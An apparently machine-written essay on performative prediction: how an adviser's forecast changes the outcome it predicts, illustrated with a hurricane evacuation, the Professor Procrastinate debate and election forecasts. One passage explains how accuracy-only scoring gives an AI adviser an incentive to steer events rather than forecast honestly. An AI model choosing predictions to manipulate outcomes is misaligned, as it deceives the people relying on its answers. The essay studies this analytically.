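# What an AI adviser should assume people will do with its answer

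## Why an adviser must assume something about its listener

An adviser, such as a doctor, a central bank, a weather service or an AI system, answers questions for someone else, who then decides what to do. Many of these questions are about things that the listener's decision will affect. The answer to such a question helps cause the outcome it describes, so the adviser cannot work out a correct answer without assuming something about how the listener will respond. An adviser who never considers this still makes an assumption, usually that people will keep behaving as they did in the records the adviser learned from.

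The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would prompt economic activity that made the forecast wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought this problem affects forecasts of social events but not of natural events.

Hurricane forecasting involves both kinds of prediction. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. A forecast of a storm's path doesn't change the path, but a forecast of how many people the storm will hurt can change that number, because people hear it and leave.

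### A storm and a mayor

Suppose a hurricane is heading for a coastal town, and the mayor asks an adviser how likely it is to cause heavy casualties. The adviser knows that the chance is exactly 0.40 if the townspeople stay and 0.02 if they evacuate, and the mayor decides for everyone. But the adviser doesn't know the mayor's *response policy*, which is the rule, possibly random, that determines what a listener does after each answer the adviser might give.

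Write e(p) for the chance that the town evacuates after the adviser announces the number p. The chance of heavy casualties is then

0.40 × (1 − e(p)) + 0.02 × e(p) = 0.40 − 0.38 × e(p).

If this formula returns the p that the adviser announced, p is a *self-consistent answer*, or fixed point, which means it is still correct after the mayor has heard it and reacted.

If the mayor will keep everyone at home no matter what the adviser says, e(p) is always zero, so the answer is 0.40 and stays true after the mayor hears it.

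Suppose instead that the mayor evacuates on hearing 0.10 or more. If the adviser announces 0.40, the town leaves and the chance drops to 0.02. If the adviser corrects the figure to 0.02, the town stays and the chance is 0.40 again. No number remains true once the mayor has heard it, because any number from 0.10 upward makes the true chance 0.02 and any lower number makes it 0.40. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a pandemic version, in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing prevents the cases.

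The adviser can give a self-consistent answer if the mayor responds less abruptly. Suppose the chance of evacuation equals the number the adviser announces, so the town evacuates one time in ten after hearing 0.10. A self-consistent answer must then satisfy p = 0.40 − 0.38p, which gives p = 0.40 / 1.38, or about 0.29. If the adviser announces 0.29, the town evacuates with probability 0.29, and the chance of heavy casualties is about 0.29. At least one self-consistent answer always exists when the chance of evacuation changes without jumps as the announced number changes.

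Randomising the forecast partly solves the problem of the jumpy mayor. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can stay calibrated however people react, even if their reactions jump. Calibrated means, roughly, that events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and Perdomo's guarantee holds up to a small error and against a set of tests fixed in advance. Over many storms, the adviser could announce 0.10 in 79% of cases and 0.0999 in the other 21%. The town would leave in the 79% and stay in the 21%, and heavy casualties would follow about 10% of the time. The record would look calibrated to anyone who rounds the forecasts to two decimals. But each announcement would still be wrong once heard, and the town would be running a 10% risk when a 2% risk was available.

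Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. The storm forecast is self-negating, like a forecast of light traffic that draws drivers onto the road. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can cause the default.

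### Giving both risks

The adviser can also report both risks, 0.40 if people stay and 0.02 if they evacuate, instead of a single number. This is an *option-by-option answer*, a separate forecast for each action the listener could take. It is correct for the stubborn, jumpy and gradual mayors, because a mayor's policy affects which action the town takes but not how dangerous each action is. Boeken and colleagues likewise get a correct forecast in the Covid-19 example by giving one figure with distancing and one without.

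This approach requires two conditions. First, each figure must describe what would happen if someone simply set the action (*intervening*), rather than what the action reveals about the storm (*conditioning*), because towns that stay put may well be the ones facing weaker storms. Second, the announcement must affect the outcome only through the action. If a frightening pair of numbers could also panic drivers onto a flooded bridge, the risk of evacuating would depend on the announcement. Boeken and colleagues prove that when the second condition fails, some cases have no correct answer, even if the adviser gives a separate figure for each option.

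Two chances as far apart as 0.40 and 0.02 are of little use to a hospital director deciding how many beds to staff tonight. The director wants the overall chance, and to calculate it, someone has to estimate how likely the town is to leave.

### Three assumptions about the listener

The *fixed-policy assumption* is that the adviser's answer won't affect what the listener does. The adviser need not assume that the listener will stay at home. For example, if it assumes a 30% chance of evacuation, its answer is 0.40 − 0.38 × 0.3, or 0.286.

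People sometimes behave as if advice had made no difference. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Decision-makers chose how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to an AI chatbot, another participant or nobody. They rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.8 with the chatbot, £28.3 with a human and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

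That result supports a fixed policy less strongly than it appears to. The Bayesian evidence for "no difference" was only weak to moderate, and the chatbots rarely pushed people toward a choice. When they named a sum, it averaged £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 trials. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated its listeners' views when advising them. It is still unclear what people would have done with advice that went against their wishes.

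Under the *best-response assumption*, the adviser supposes that the listener will take the option that is best given the answer. Evacuating cuts the chance of heavy casualties by 0.38, so the mayor should order an evacuation whenever 0.38 times the harm of heavy casualties outweighs the burden of moving everyone. If it does, a mayor who knows both risks evacuates, and the overall chance of heavy casualties is 0.02.

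But the adviser cannot then simply announce 0.02. A mayor who understands the figure to mean "0.02, because you will evacuate" will evacuate, but one who takes it to mean the storm is harmless will sensibly stay and face a risk of 0.40. So the adviser must make assumptions about how the listener will interpret the answer, as well as how well the listener reasons.

Real residents often use cruder rules. *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County* (Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the Florida county after two hurricanes in 2024, and 52.9% said they would evacuate only for a storm of Category 3 or above. This threshold resembles the jumpy mayor's, and it relies on a scale that measures wind speed but not flooding. Hurricane Sandy killed more than 100 people in the United States in 2012, though its winds were only 80 mph when it reached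 New Jersey.

The *mixed assumption* is that the listener follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does something else. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that people neither fully obey advice nor ignore it. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. 81% revised, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, covering about half the suggested distance. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios.

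An adviser could summarise this as "people follow with probability 0.37" and get the average portfolio about right, but it would misdescribe the individuals, most of whom followed the advice partway. That mistake is harmless when only the average matters, but it may not be in a storm, because half a town leaving is different from an even chance that the whole town leaves. If half leave, the people who stay might find clear roads if they change their minds, or they might find that the ambulance crews have gone.

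### A question about the advice itself

The mayor might also ask, "If I ask for your recommendation, how likely are casualties?" The adviser would recommend evacuation, so the answer depends on the *adherence level*, the probability that the listener carries out a recommendation. If the mayor always follows the advice, the answer is 0.02. If the mayor follows the same advice 70% of the time and otherwise keeps people at home, the answer is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134, nearly seven times as high.

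The 0.134 also depends on an assumption about what the mayor does when not following the advice. If the mayor then tosses a coin between leaving and staying, the risk in the remaining 30% of cases is 0.21 instead of 0.40, and the answer falls to 0.077.

Adherence in real storms varies enough to matter. Harvard's *Amid Hurricane Milton's devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024) reports that evacuation reached 80 to 90 percent in some key areas under mandatory orders, mostly on the coast, and around 45 to 50 percent further inland. If we crudely treat those shares as the chance that the invented town leaves, the result is between 0.06 and 0.10 for the coast and between 0.21 and 0.23 inland.

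The share of people who stay home can also change from one storm to the next in the same place. In a survey by Dunn and colleagues, 67.5% of respondents stayed home for Hurricane Helene and 28.8% for Milton, which struck about two weeks later. Part of the change came from the evacuation orders, which covered more zones the second time, and the sample was far from representative (about three quarters of respondents were women). Even so, an adviser that used the Helene figure to predict how people would respond to Milton would have been badly wrong.

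### Forecasting and recommending

Forecasting truthfully, which means finding a number that matches what will happen, is easily confused with choosing what to recommend, which means finding the action that leads to the best result. For the gradual mayor, whose chance of evacuating equals the number announced, the truthful forecast is 0.29, and it leaves the town with a 29% chance of heavy casualties. Announcing 1.00 would empty the town and lower that chance to 2%, but the forecast would be grossly false. The adviser can instead recommend evacuating, which is the better recommendation in every case and requires no false number.

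Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related distinction within forecasting. A forecaster can reduce its errors by *learning*, which means fitting its predictions to the world as it is, or by *steering*, which means pushing the world toward a state that is easier to predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes honestly predicting the consequences of actions from choosing predictions to influence outcomes.

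Rewarding an adviser for accuracy does not ensure that it stays honest. The usual method is a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast earns the best score on average, provided that the forecast does not affect the event. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With the stubborn mayor, the chance is 0.40 whatever the adviser announces, so announcing 0.40 gives the smallest expected penalty.

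*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that without the proviso, every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest forecast earns the maximum expected score) can fail, even where exactly one self-consistent answer exists. This happens with the gradual mayor. Announcing the self-consistent 0.29 gives the adviser an average Brier penalty of 0.206. Announcing 0.34 lowers the penalty to 0.202, although the true chance after that announcement is 0.27. The higher forecast leads more people to evacuate, which makes casualties less likely, and a less likely event is easier to predict. The difference is tiny, but it gives an adviser rewarded only for accuracy a stake in whether the town evacuates.

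An honest adviser sometimes has to choose between several true answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action, how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, so a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become true if the oracle announced it. Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence people, since that is why they consult an oracle, but worries that the oracle must pick one of the three truthful numbers and so largely decide whether the company survives.

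## Professor Procrastinate: advising someone who will not follow through

The mayor in the hurricane example had one decision to make, but many listeners have to take a first step now and later do the work that makes it worthwhile. An adviser who answers a question about the first step has to assume something about whether the listener will do that work. Moral philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1970s, often using the example of Professor Procrastinate.

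Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, imagined a Professor Procrastinate who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. If he declines, someone else will write a weaker review. The worst outcome is that he accepts and no review appears. The philosopher Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, had described a similar professor in 1978, one who agrees to comment on a student's paper and then doesn't.

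Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. In the original case, the professor would definitely not write, but a real adviser would have only a probability. If the chance of his writing is 10%, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the adviser should tell him to decline. The adviser should tell him to accept only if that chance is above 50%, since at 50% both options are worth 5. The 10% is an adherence level for writing only, since this professor will readily accept if the adviser tells him to.

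### Possibilism and actualism

*Possibilism* is the view that you should take a first step if it belongs to the best course of action open to you. Procrastinate can accept and write, and nothing else he can do is better, so possibilism implies that he ought to accept. *Actualism* is the view that you should judge each first step by what you would actually do after taking it. If Procrastinate accepted, he would not write, so actualism implies that he ought to decline.

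According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), defenders of possibilism include Patricia Greenspan, Richmond Thomason, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently developed the first versions of actualism in 1976, and Jackson and Pargetter defended another version ten years later.

Both sides agree that the professor can write the review and that he won't. So a possibilist doesn't make the best-response assumption as a prediction, and may be quite sure that Procrastinate will fail. But the possibilist holds that this has no bearing on what he ought to do, because he can avoid failing. Baker writes in *Knowing Yourself* that Procrastinate suffers from "a vice, not a compulsion".

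The early case for actualism rests on a comparison with other people. You wouldn't leave confidential records out in your office if you expected students to read them. Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, asks why you should treat your own weaknesses differently. If you know that you can't resist reading letters of recommendation about yourself, you should stay away from them. You can decide today not to look tomorrow, but you can also change your mind, so Goldman argues that you have no more direct control over your future actions than over anyone else's. One of her examples is a lazy academic who could volunteer to run the department's job placement service and, with hard work, would find good positions for all the graduate students. But the academic would shirk, leaving most of the students without jobs, and a competent colleague is ready to do the work instead.

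Thomason objected that this kind of reasoning treats your future self as a separate agent. Baker grants that the objection has some merit, but replies that his own future self "frequently lets me down". Still, Goldman's comparison seems too strong for many people. Someone who resolves today to do something tomorrow often does it, and nobody can make a resolution on another person's behalf. Goldman revised the theory two years later to allow for this.

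### A first step toward the worst result

Possibilism looks worst when the stakes are high. In one version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the professor agrees to comment on a student's paper and never does, so the student gets no job offer and commits suicide. Possibilists must still hold that the professor ought to agree, however bad the worst outcome is and however unlikely he is to write the comments. If we value the worst outcome at −20 instead of 0, an adviser who works with probabilities would need to be more than 83% sure that the professor will write them before recommending that he accept.

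Greenspan and Zimmerman reply by separating unconditional obligations from conditional ones. The professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. He prevents the disaster only if he acts on the conditional obligation, and then he violates the unconditional one. Others still have grounds to blame him for that, but the unconditional obligation no longer guides what he does.

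Goldman argued from how we advise friends. Suppose a politically radical friend is offered a job at a university whose social climate would turn them into a conservative elitist. You might well advise them against taking it, and Goldman thinks you would be irresponsible to ignore the same weakness in yourself. By the same reasoning, if a good adviser would tell Procrastinate to decline, then Procrastinate ought to decline.

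Feldman answers that good advice can be false. The adviser, too, should do the best she can, and since nothing she says will get the review written, the best she can do is get him to decline. She should therefore tell him that he ought to decline, though this is untrue. Feldman compares her to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right.

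The example shows that useful advice and true advice can differ, much as announcing a false 1.00 would have emptied the mayor's town. But it doesn't match the professor's case very well. Telling the contrary child "left" gets him to turn right, as he ought to, whereas telling Procrastinate to decline gets him to do what, according to Feldman, he ought not to do. The professor's adviser also doesn't need to say anything false, because "It will turn out better if you decline" is true on both views and is probably what he wanted to know.

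### Excusing people because of their own faults

Actualism has the opposite problem. A diligent professor would have to accept the invitation, while Procrastinate escapes the duty because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case. A murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, in which case he will stop. He could kill nobody at all, but actualists have to conclude that he ought to kill someone today.

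Baker adapts an example from the philosopher Jennie Louise. Sarah is in the control room of a power plant that is about to explode. If she holds down a lever, everyone will live, but there is a spider on it, and she is afraid of spiders. She could keep holding it despite her fear, but she would eventually choose to let go and run, and everyone else would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves now, half of her colleagues will survive. Baker insists that Sarah can't justify the deaths of the other half by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die. That seems right, but someone advising her by phone who knew for certain how she would behave should surely tell her to sound the alarm, because advice can be right for a person without excusing what the person does.

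Jackson and Pargetter tried to avoid the charge by making "ought" depend on which options we are comparing. Procrastinate ought to decline if the choice is between accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if the choice is between complete courses of action. He can't do both, yet Jackson and Pargetter also held that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought. They answered that he has a duty to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, he would no longer have that duty.

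*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this solution breaks down when the adviser knows only the probability that the professor will write the review. Suppose that probability is 10%, and the professor accepts and then surprises everyone by writing it. Accepting was still worth only 1 when he chose it, so he still had a duty to decline, and he violated it. The essay concludes that he simply ought to decline. It would be desirable for him to violate that duty and write the review against the odds, but he has no separate obligation to "accept and write".

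Comparing only two options at a time can also produce strange advice. Imagine a man who could go to work or gamble at home, but who will kill someone at home if he doesn't gamble. If we compare only gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) treats such disputes as mostly verbal, since everybody agrees that gambling beats killing and that going to work beats both. But the difference matters to an adviser, because "You should gamble" would be terrible advice to a man who would go to work if someone suggested it.

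A more promising reply to the charge of excusing people depends on why a person settles for second best. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses two versions of the philosopher Stephen White's character Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. In one, Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In the other, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip later, when it would do the friend far more damage. White's rule is that you may not use your own expected wrongdoing to gain benefits that a better person would have to give up. Hieronymi says, slightly differently, that when you reason your way to a second-best plan, the values you would want to act on if you could rely on yourself should still constrain you.

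Under White's rule, Procrastinate may decline so that the book gets a competent review, but not on the grounds that he would never write the review and might as well enjoy his free weekends. An adviser who accepts the rule should therefore leave those weekends out of the 5 points for declining. The rule doesn't help with the murderer, because he gains nothing by killing one person to save ten others from himself.

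Possibilism can also excuse people too easily. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could donate to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but who will donate only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to say he may play, because playing and then donating is as good as anything else he could do.

### Hybrid views

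*Securitism* is a middle position between actualism and possibilism, on which people should do the best they can secure by what they intend now. Suppose one professor would write the review if he sincerely resolved to, but he plans to accept without resolving to write it. Another would sincerely resolve today to write it and still fail next month. Possibilists tell both to accept, and simple actualists tell both to decline. Securitists tell the first to accept and write, and the second to decline.

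Goldman moved to a view of this kind in 1978 because of an example about driving. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes illegally, and she isn't going to accelerate. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her own lane and hits the truck. The adviser goes wrong by treating each choice in turn as settled when Jones is still making both. Goldman instead compared complete combinations of what Jones could do at that moment. The best combination is to stay in her lane and not accelerate.

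Douglas Portmore developed securitism further in 2011, and his *Opting for the Best* returns to the question of whether to hold a person's predictable future misbehaviour fixed. Timmerman and other critics, including Vessel in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2016), think the old objection applies to securitism too. If no intention the murderer could form today would restrain him tomorrow, a securitist must also tell him to kill one person now, so securitism demands less of people whose vices are more hardened.

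The advice can also change with time. Jacob Ross imagines Sally, a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt. Nothing she can intend today will stop her from killing at least one person in five years, though she will be able to refrain when the day comes. Portmore's view implies that, as of today, she ought to kill exactly one person in five years, but that when the day comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross thinks a theory shouldn't prescribe an act it will later forbid, and he proposes that at every moment people ought to do the best they can at that moment.

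Other hybrid views use two kinds of "ought". Timmerman and Yishai Cohen side with the possibilists about moral obligation but add a practical "ought" that allows for a person's shortcomings. In their example, Brandi could go to Chad's gig and be supportive, but if she went, she would hurt him deeply. Morally, she ought to go. In the practical sense, as Timmerman explains it, she ought to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. An adviser who wants things to go well has to use the practical "ought", but can still agree with the possibilists about who is to blame.

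Michael McKinsey went further in 1979 and ranked obligations in levels. Suppose Ben has three buttons that kill one, two and three people respectively, and he presses the third. He has violated a primary obligation to press no button, a secondary obligation to press the first, and a third-level obligation to press the second. If he had pressed the second, he would have violated only the first two obligations. These levels work like advice with fallbacks, though Ben has a fallback obligation only if he is going to violate the ones above it.

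### Setting an example and giving advice

The philosopher Michael Smith made advice part of the theory of reasons itself.

Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, borrowed a case Gary Watson had published twenty years earlier about a squash player who has just lost badly. The sporting thing to do is walk over and shake the winner's hand, but the loser is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he gets close.

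Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, sets out the two models that Smith contrasted. Suppose a player is so furious at losing that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. On the *example model*, you have reason to do what you would be motivated to do if you were rational. The player has reason to shake hands, because if he were rational he would feel no urge to hit anyone. On the *advice model*, you have reason to do what your rational self would advise you to do. The player's rational self knows about his temper and would advise him to leave the court.

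Johnson thinks the example model can easily cope with Smith's criticisms. Baker explains why this is difficult. If the player's anger is part of his situation, a perfect agent can't be in the same situation, because a perfect agent wouldn't be angry. Johnson also argues that, so far as Smith's theory concerns advice, it no longer explains how reasons connect with motivation, which was its purpose. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the advice model on this point, arguing that the model depends heavily on the actual person's psychology.

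Even if Smith is right, the advice model doesn't decide between possibilism and actualism. The rational self could also say, "Shake hands and keep your temper", and the player is free to do so. The advice becomes "leave the court" only when the adviser takes the expected punch as given. Baker, who retells the story with a tennis player named Bob, is torn. The expected punch is a decisive reason for Bob to stay away, but snubbing an opponent is still rude, and a bad temper doesn't make it right. Baker imagines a second player, just as furious, who controls himself and shakes hands. The winner could fairly resent Bob but not the second player. Baker concludes that ordinary moral beliefs about such cases are inconsistent, so any solution will have to give up one of them.

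### "Accept and write, but if you will not write, decline"

An adviser might try to satisfy everyone by giving Procrastinate both halves of the answer. This conditional advice ranks his three courses correctly and rules out the worst one. Possibilists can accept it as an unconditional obligation followed by a conditional one, and Jackson and Pargetter can accept it as two answers to two different comparisons. It stays correct whatever the listener does, like the pair of risks the adviser gave the mayor.

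The mayor, however, could choose between the two risks on the spot. Procrastinate has to answer the invitation today, and he can't write the review today. To use the advice, he has to predict whether he will write the review later, and the advice doesn't tell him that. If he is an optimist, he will hear "accept and write", accept, and probably write nothing. An adviser who knows there is a 10% chance that he will write it, but doesn't tell him, has said nothing false but has left him likely to make a choice worth 1 instead of one worth 5.

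The condition "if you will not write" also doesn't work with probabilities, because at 10% nobody knows whether he will write. The adviser could instead say, "Accept only if you are more likely than not to write." But that threshold depends on the values 10, 5 and 0, and a professor who cares more about the harm of a missing review should require a higher probability.

The advice also doesn't settle whether he does wrong by declining. Suppose he admits that he won't write. An actualist concludes that he ought to decline, and so does nothing wrong by declining. A possibilist says that he still owes the journal a review, and that declining is only the best way of failing in that duty. He declines on either view, but if the possibilist is right, he may owe someone an apology.

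There is also a risk that he will treat the condition as a fact he can only observe. Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether you *will* do something, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether *to* do it, which you answer with reasons for and against. However much evidence Procrastinate has that he will put the review off, he still has to decide each day whether to work on it. If he pretends that the prediction settles the decision, he is deceiving himself. But Hieronymi thinks he can use such predictions to plan. She thinks it would be irresponsible for him merely to resolve harder, and that he should decline if he can't find a way to make himself write.

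In Hieronymi's view, the best response to a predicted failure is usually to find a way to make follow-through more likely, which the two-part advice leaves out. Procrastinate could make a side bet that he will finish on time. If the bet raised the chance of a review from 10% to 80% but took 1 point off the value of accepting, accepting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is better than declining.

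The advice might also change the odds, since the adviser's 10% estimate was for a professor who hadn't yet heard it. Being told "If you will not write, decline" could provoke him into writing, or it could make him more comfortable thinking of himself as someone who doesn't.

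## An election forecast that voters read

The adviser's 10% estimate didn't account for how hearing it might change what Professor Procrastinate does. An election forecaster has the same problem with millions of voters. Some voters move toward a candidate because she is ahead (the *bandwagon effect*) and others because she is behind (the *underdog effect*), so an accurate forecast can become wrong once people read it.

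Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. Suppose an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes. The economist could allow for their reaction and publish a corrected price, but the growers would react to that too, and the new price would also need correcting. If this never ends, it seems nobody can publish a forecast that stays true.

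Two papers in 1954 showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, wrote about election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote mainly about market prices. Both papers are about finding a forecast that already allows for its own effect.

### The reaction function

The *reaction function* R gives the election result that would follow if the forecaster published the forecast p. It combines the voters' response policy with the votes this policy produces. A *private forecast* is one the forecaster keeps to herself. If she publishes it unchanged, she is making the fixed-policy assumption.

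Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. There is a mild bandwagon effect, so that each point by which a published forecast differs from 50% moves the result 0.3 points in the same direction:

R(p) = 0.48 + 0.3(p − 0.5).

If the forecaster publishes her private forecast of 48%, the candidate gets 47.4%. If she publishes 47.4% instead, the candidate gets 47.22%. Each correction is 0.3 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge on a number that she can calculate directly. Setting R(p) equal to p gives p = 0.33 / 0.7, or about 0.471, so if she publishes 47.1%, the candidate gets 47.1%.

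With an underdog effect of the same size, the plus sign before 0.3 becomes a minus. Publishing a forecast of 48% then results in the candidate getting 48.6%, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.63 / 1.3, or about 48.5%.

A self-consistent answer can exist even when repeated corrections never reach it. Suppose the underdog effect is five times as strong, so that raising the forecast by one point lowers the result by 1.5 points. A forecast of 49.2% would then be right, but a forecaster who starts at 48% and keeps correcting will go to 51%, then 46.5%, then 53.25%, moving further from 49.2% each time.

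Such a number must exist if R is continuous. On a graph with the forecast p along the bottom and the result R(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1, forecast and result are equal along the diagonal. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal, because the result can't be below 0 when the forecast is 0. It ends on or below the diagonal, because the result can't be above 1 when the forecast is 1. A continuous curve has no jumps, so it must meet the diagonal at least once.

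This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in one dimension. The full theorem covers several quantities at once, and Grunberg and Modigliani used it to extend their result to forecasts of many variables. They concluded that a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can normally make a correct public one.

Several answers can also be correct, as they were for the founder's startup. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper could put the chance of a bank run at 10%, 60% or 90%, and whichever forecast it published would be correct.

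### Reactions that jump

The proof fails if the curve can jump across the diagonal, as it did with the jumpy mayor. The curve would also jump in an election if a candidate's supporters became complacent when the forecast gave her 50% or more, so that she got 47%, but rallied when it gave her any less, so that she got 52%.

A sudden bandwagon effect can't rule out a correct forecast, because only a downward jump can do that. Suppose a small party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. If the forecast is below 5%, many supporters abandon the party and it gets 3%. If the forecast is 5% or more, they stay and it gets 6%. This reaction jumps upward, and 3% and 6% are both correct forecasts. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it can avoid touching it only by jumping downward, which is what a sudden underdog effect can cause, as with the complacent supporters.

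Anyone who can write a short computer program could build a machine that produces this kind of downward jump. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. You enter a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one.

Philosophers have discussed such devices since the 1960s because they seem to conflict with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle, and so could predict everything. But if it had to enter its prediction into the box, it would be wrong every time. More computing power wouldn't help, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash.

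Ismael answers that determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the universe could be such an intelligence. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if nothing is missing from the list, because one more object could always change the forces. Nothing inside the universe could establish that its list was complete, however many facts it collected.

However, a forecaster who knows how the box works can predict it without being Laplace's intelligence. She can put a correct prediction in a sealed envelope, or say truthfully, "It will flash whichever colour you don't enter." But any single colour she enters will be wrong. A box that reverses its input can still allow a correct forecast to be entered. If it accepted a probability p of green and then flashed green with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

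Grunberg and Modigliani knew that their result didn't cover people who set out to prove the forecaster wrong. They compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, but they doubted that it mattered much in practice. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, thinks it might matter. When a government caps prices based on an official forecast of supply, firms could deliberately produce less so that the forecast fails and the government raises the cap. Shortages often follow price caps, but they have other explanations, and Harel concedes that firms would hide such a scheme. A national election forecast would fail this way only if a great many people voted against their own preferences.

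### Whole votes and round numbers

Critics soon objected that real elections don't have continuous reaction functions. Harel reports Karl Egil Aubert's 1982 argument that in a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40% or 50% but never 47.1%, so the results move in steps. Øfsti and Østerberg pointed out that voters also read forecasts as round numbers. Their *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* calls Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem misplaced.

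Rounding can leave the forecaster with no accurate forecast to publish. In the example with the mild underdog effect, suppose she may publish only whole percentages. If she publishes 48%, the candidate gets 48.6%, which rounds to 49%. If she publishes 49%, the candidate gets 48.3%, which rounds to 48%. No other whole number matches the rounded result either.

But both forecasts are wrong by less than one point, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. The fact that votes come in whole numbers matters even less. With reactions this mild, some forecast will always be within one vote of the result, and one vote could decide an election among ten people but hardly ever among ten million. The objection refutes the claim that an exactly correct forecast must exist, but a forecaster would rarely notice errors this small.

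Simon returned to the dispute in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), and the cosmologist John Barrow took it up in a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, insisted that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The economist Steven Durlauf had already argued, in reply to an earlier version of this point, that it missed what was at issue in self-consistent prediction. Durlauf seems to be right about large elections. Each voter makes a discrete choice, but the share of a million voters who choose a candidate can change almost smoothly with the forecast, and so can her chance of winning.

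Jumps in behaviour are more serious than jumps in counting. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, gave the example of shops that charge $39.99 instead of $40. If the shops are right about their customers, demand drops suddenly at $40, and finer measurement won't smooth out the drop. Henshel suggested that the theorem, though logically sound, might not apply to any real case. That seems too pessimistic, since published election forecasts sometimes come true, and a jump rules out a correct forecast only if it crosses the diagonal downward.

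### Knowing how voters will react

A forecaster can prove that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. To calculate 47.1%, she had to know that the reaction was 0.3 points per point.

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that anyone who can make a correct private forecast must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and so can work out how they would respond to a published one. This holds for a forecaster with a full model of voters' behaviour. But someone might predict elections well from the economy and past results without knowing how a published forecast affects turnout.

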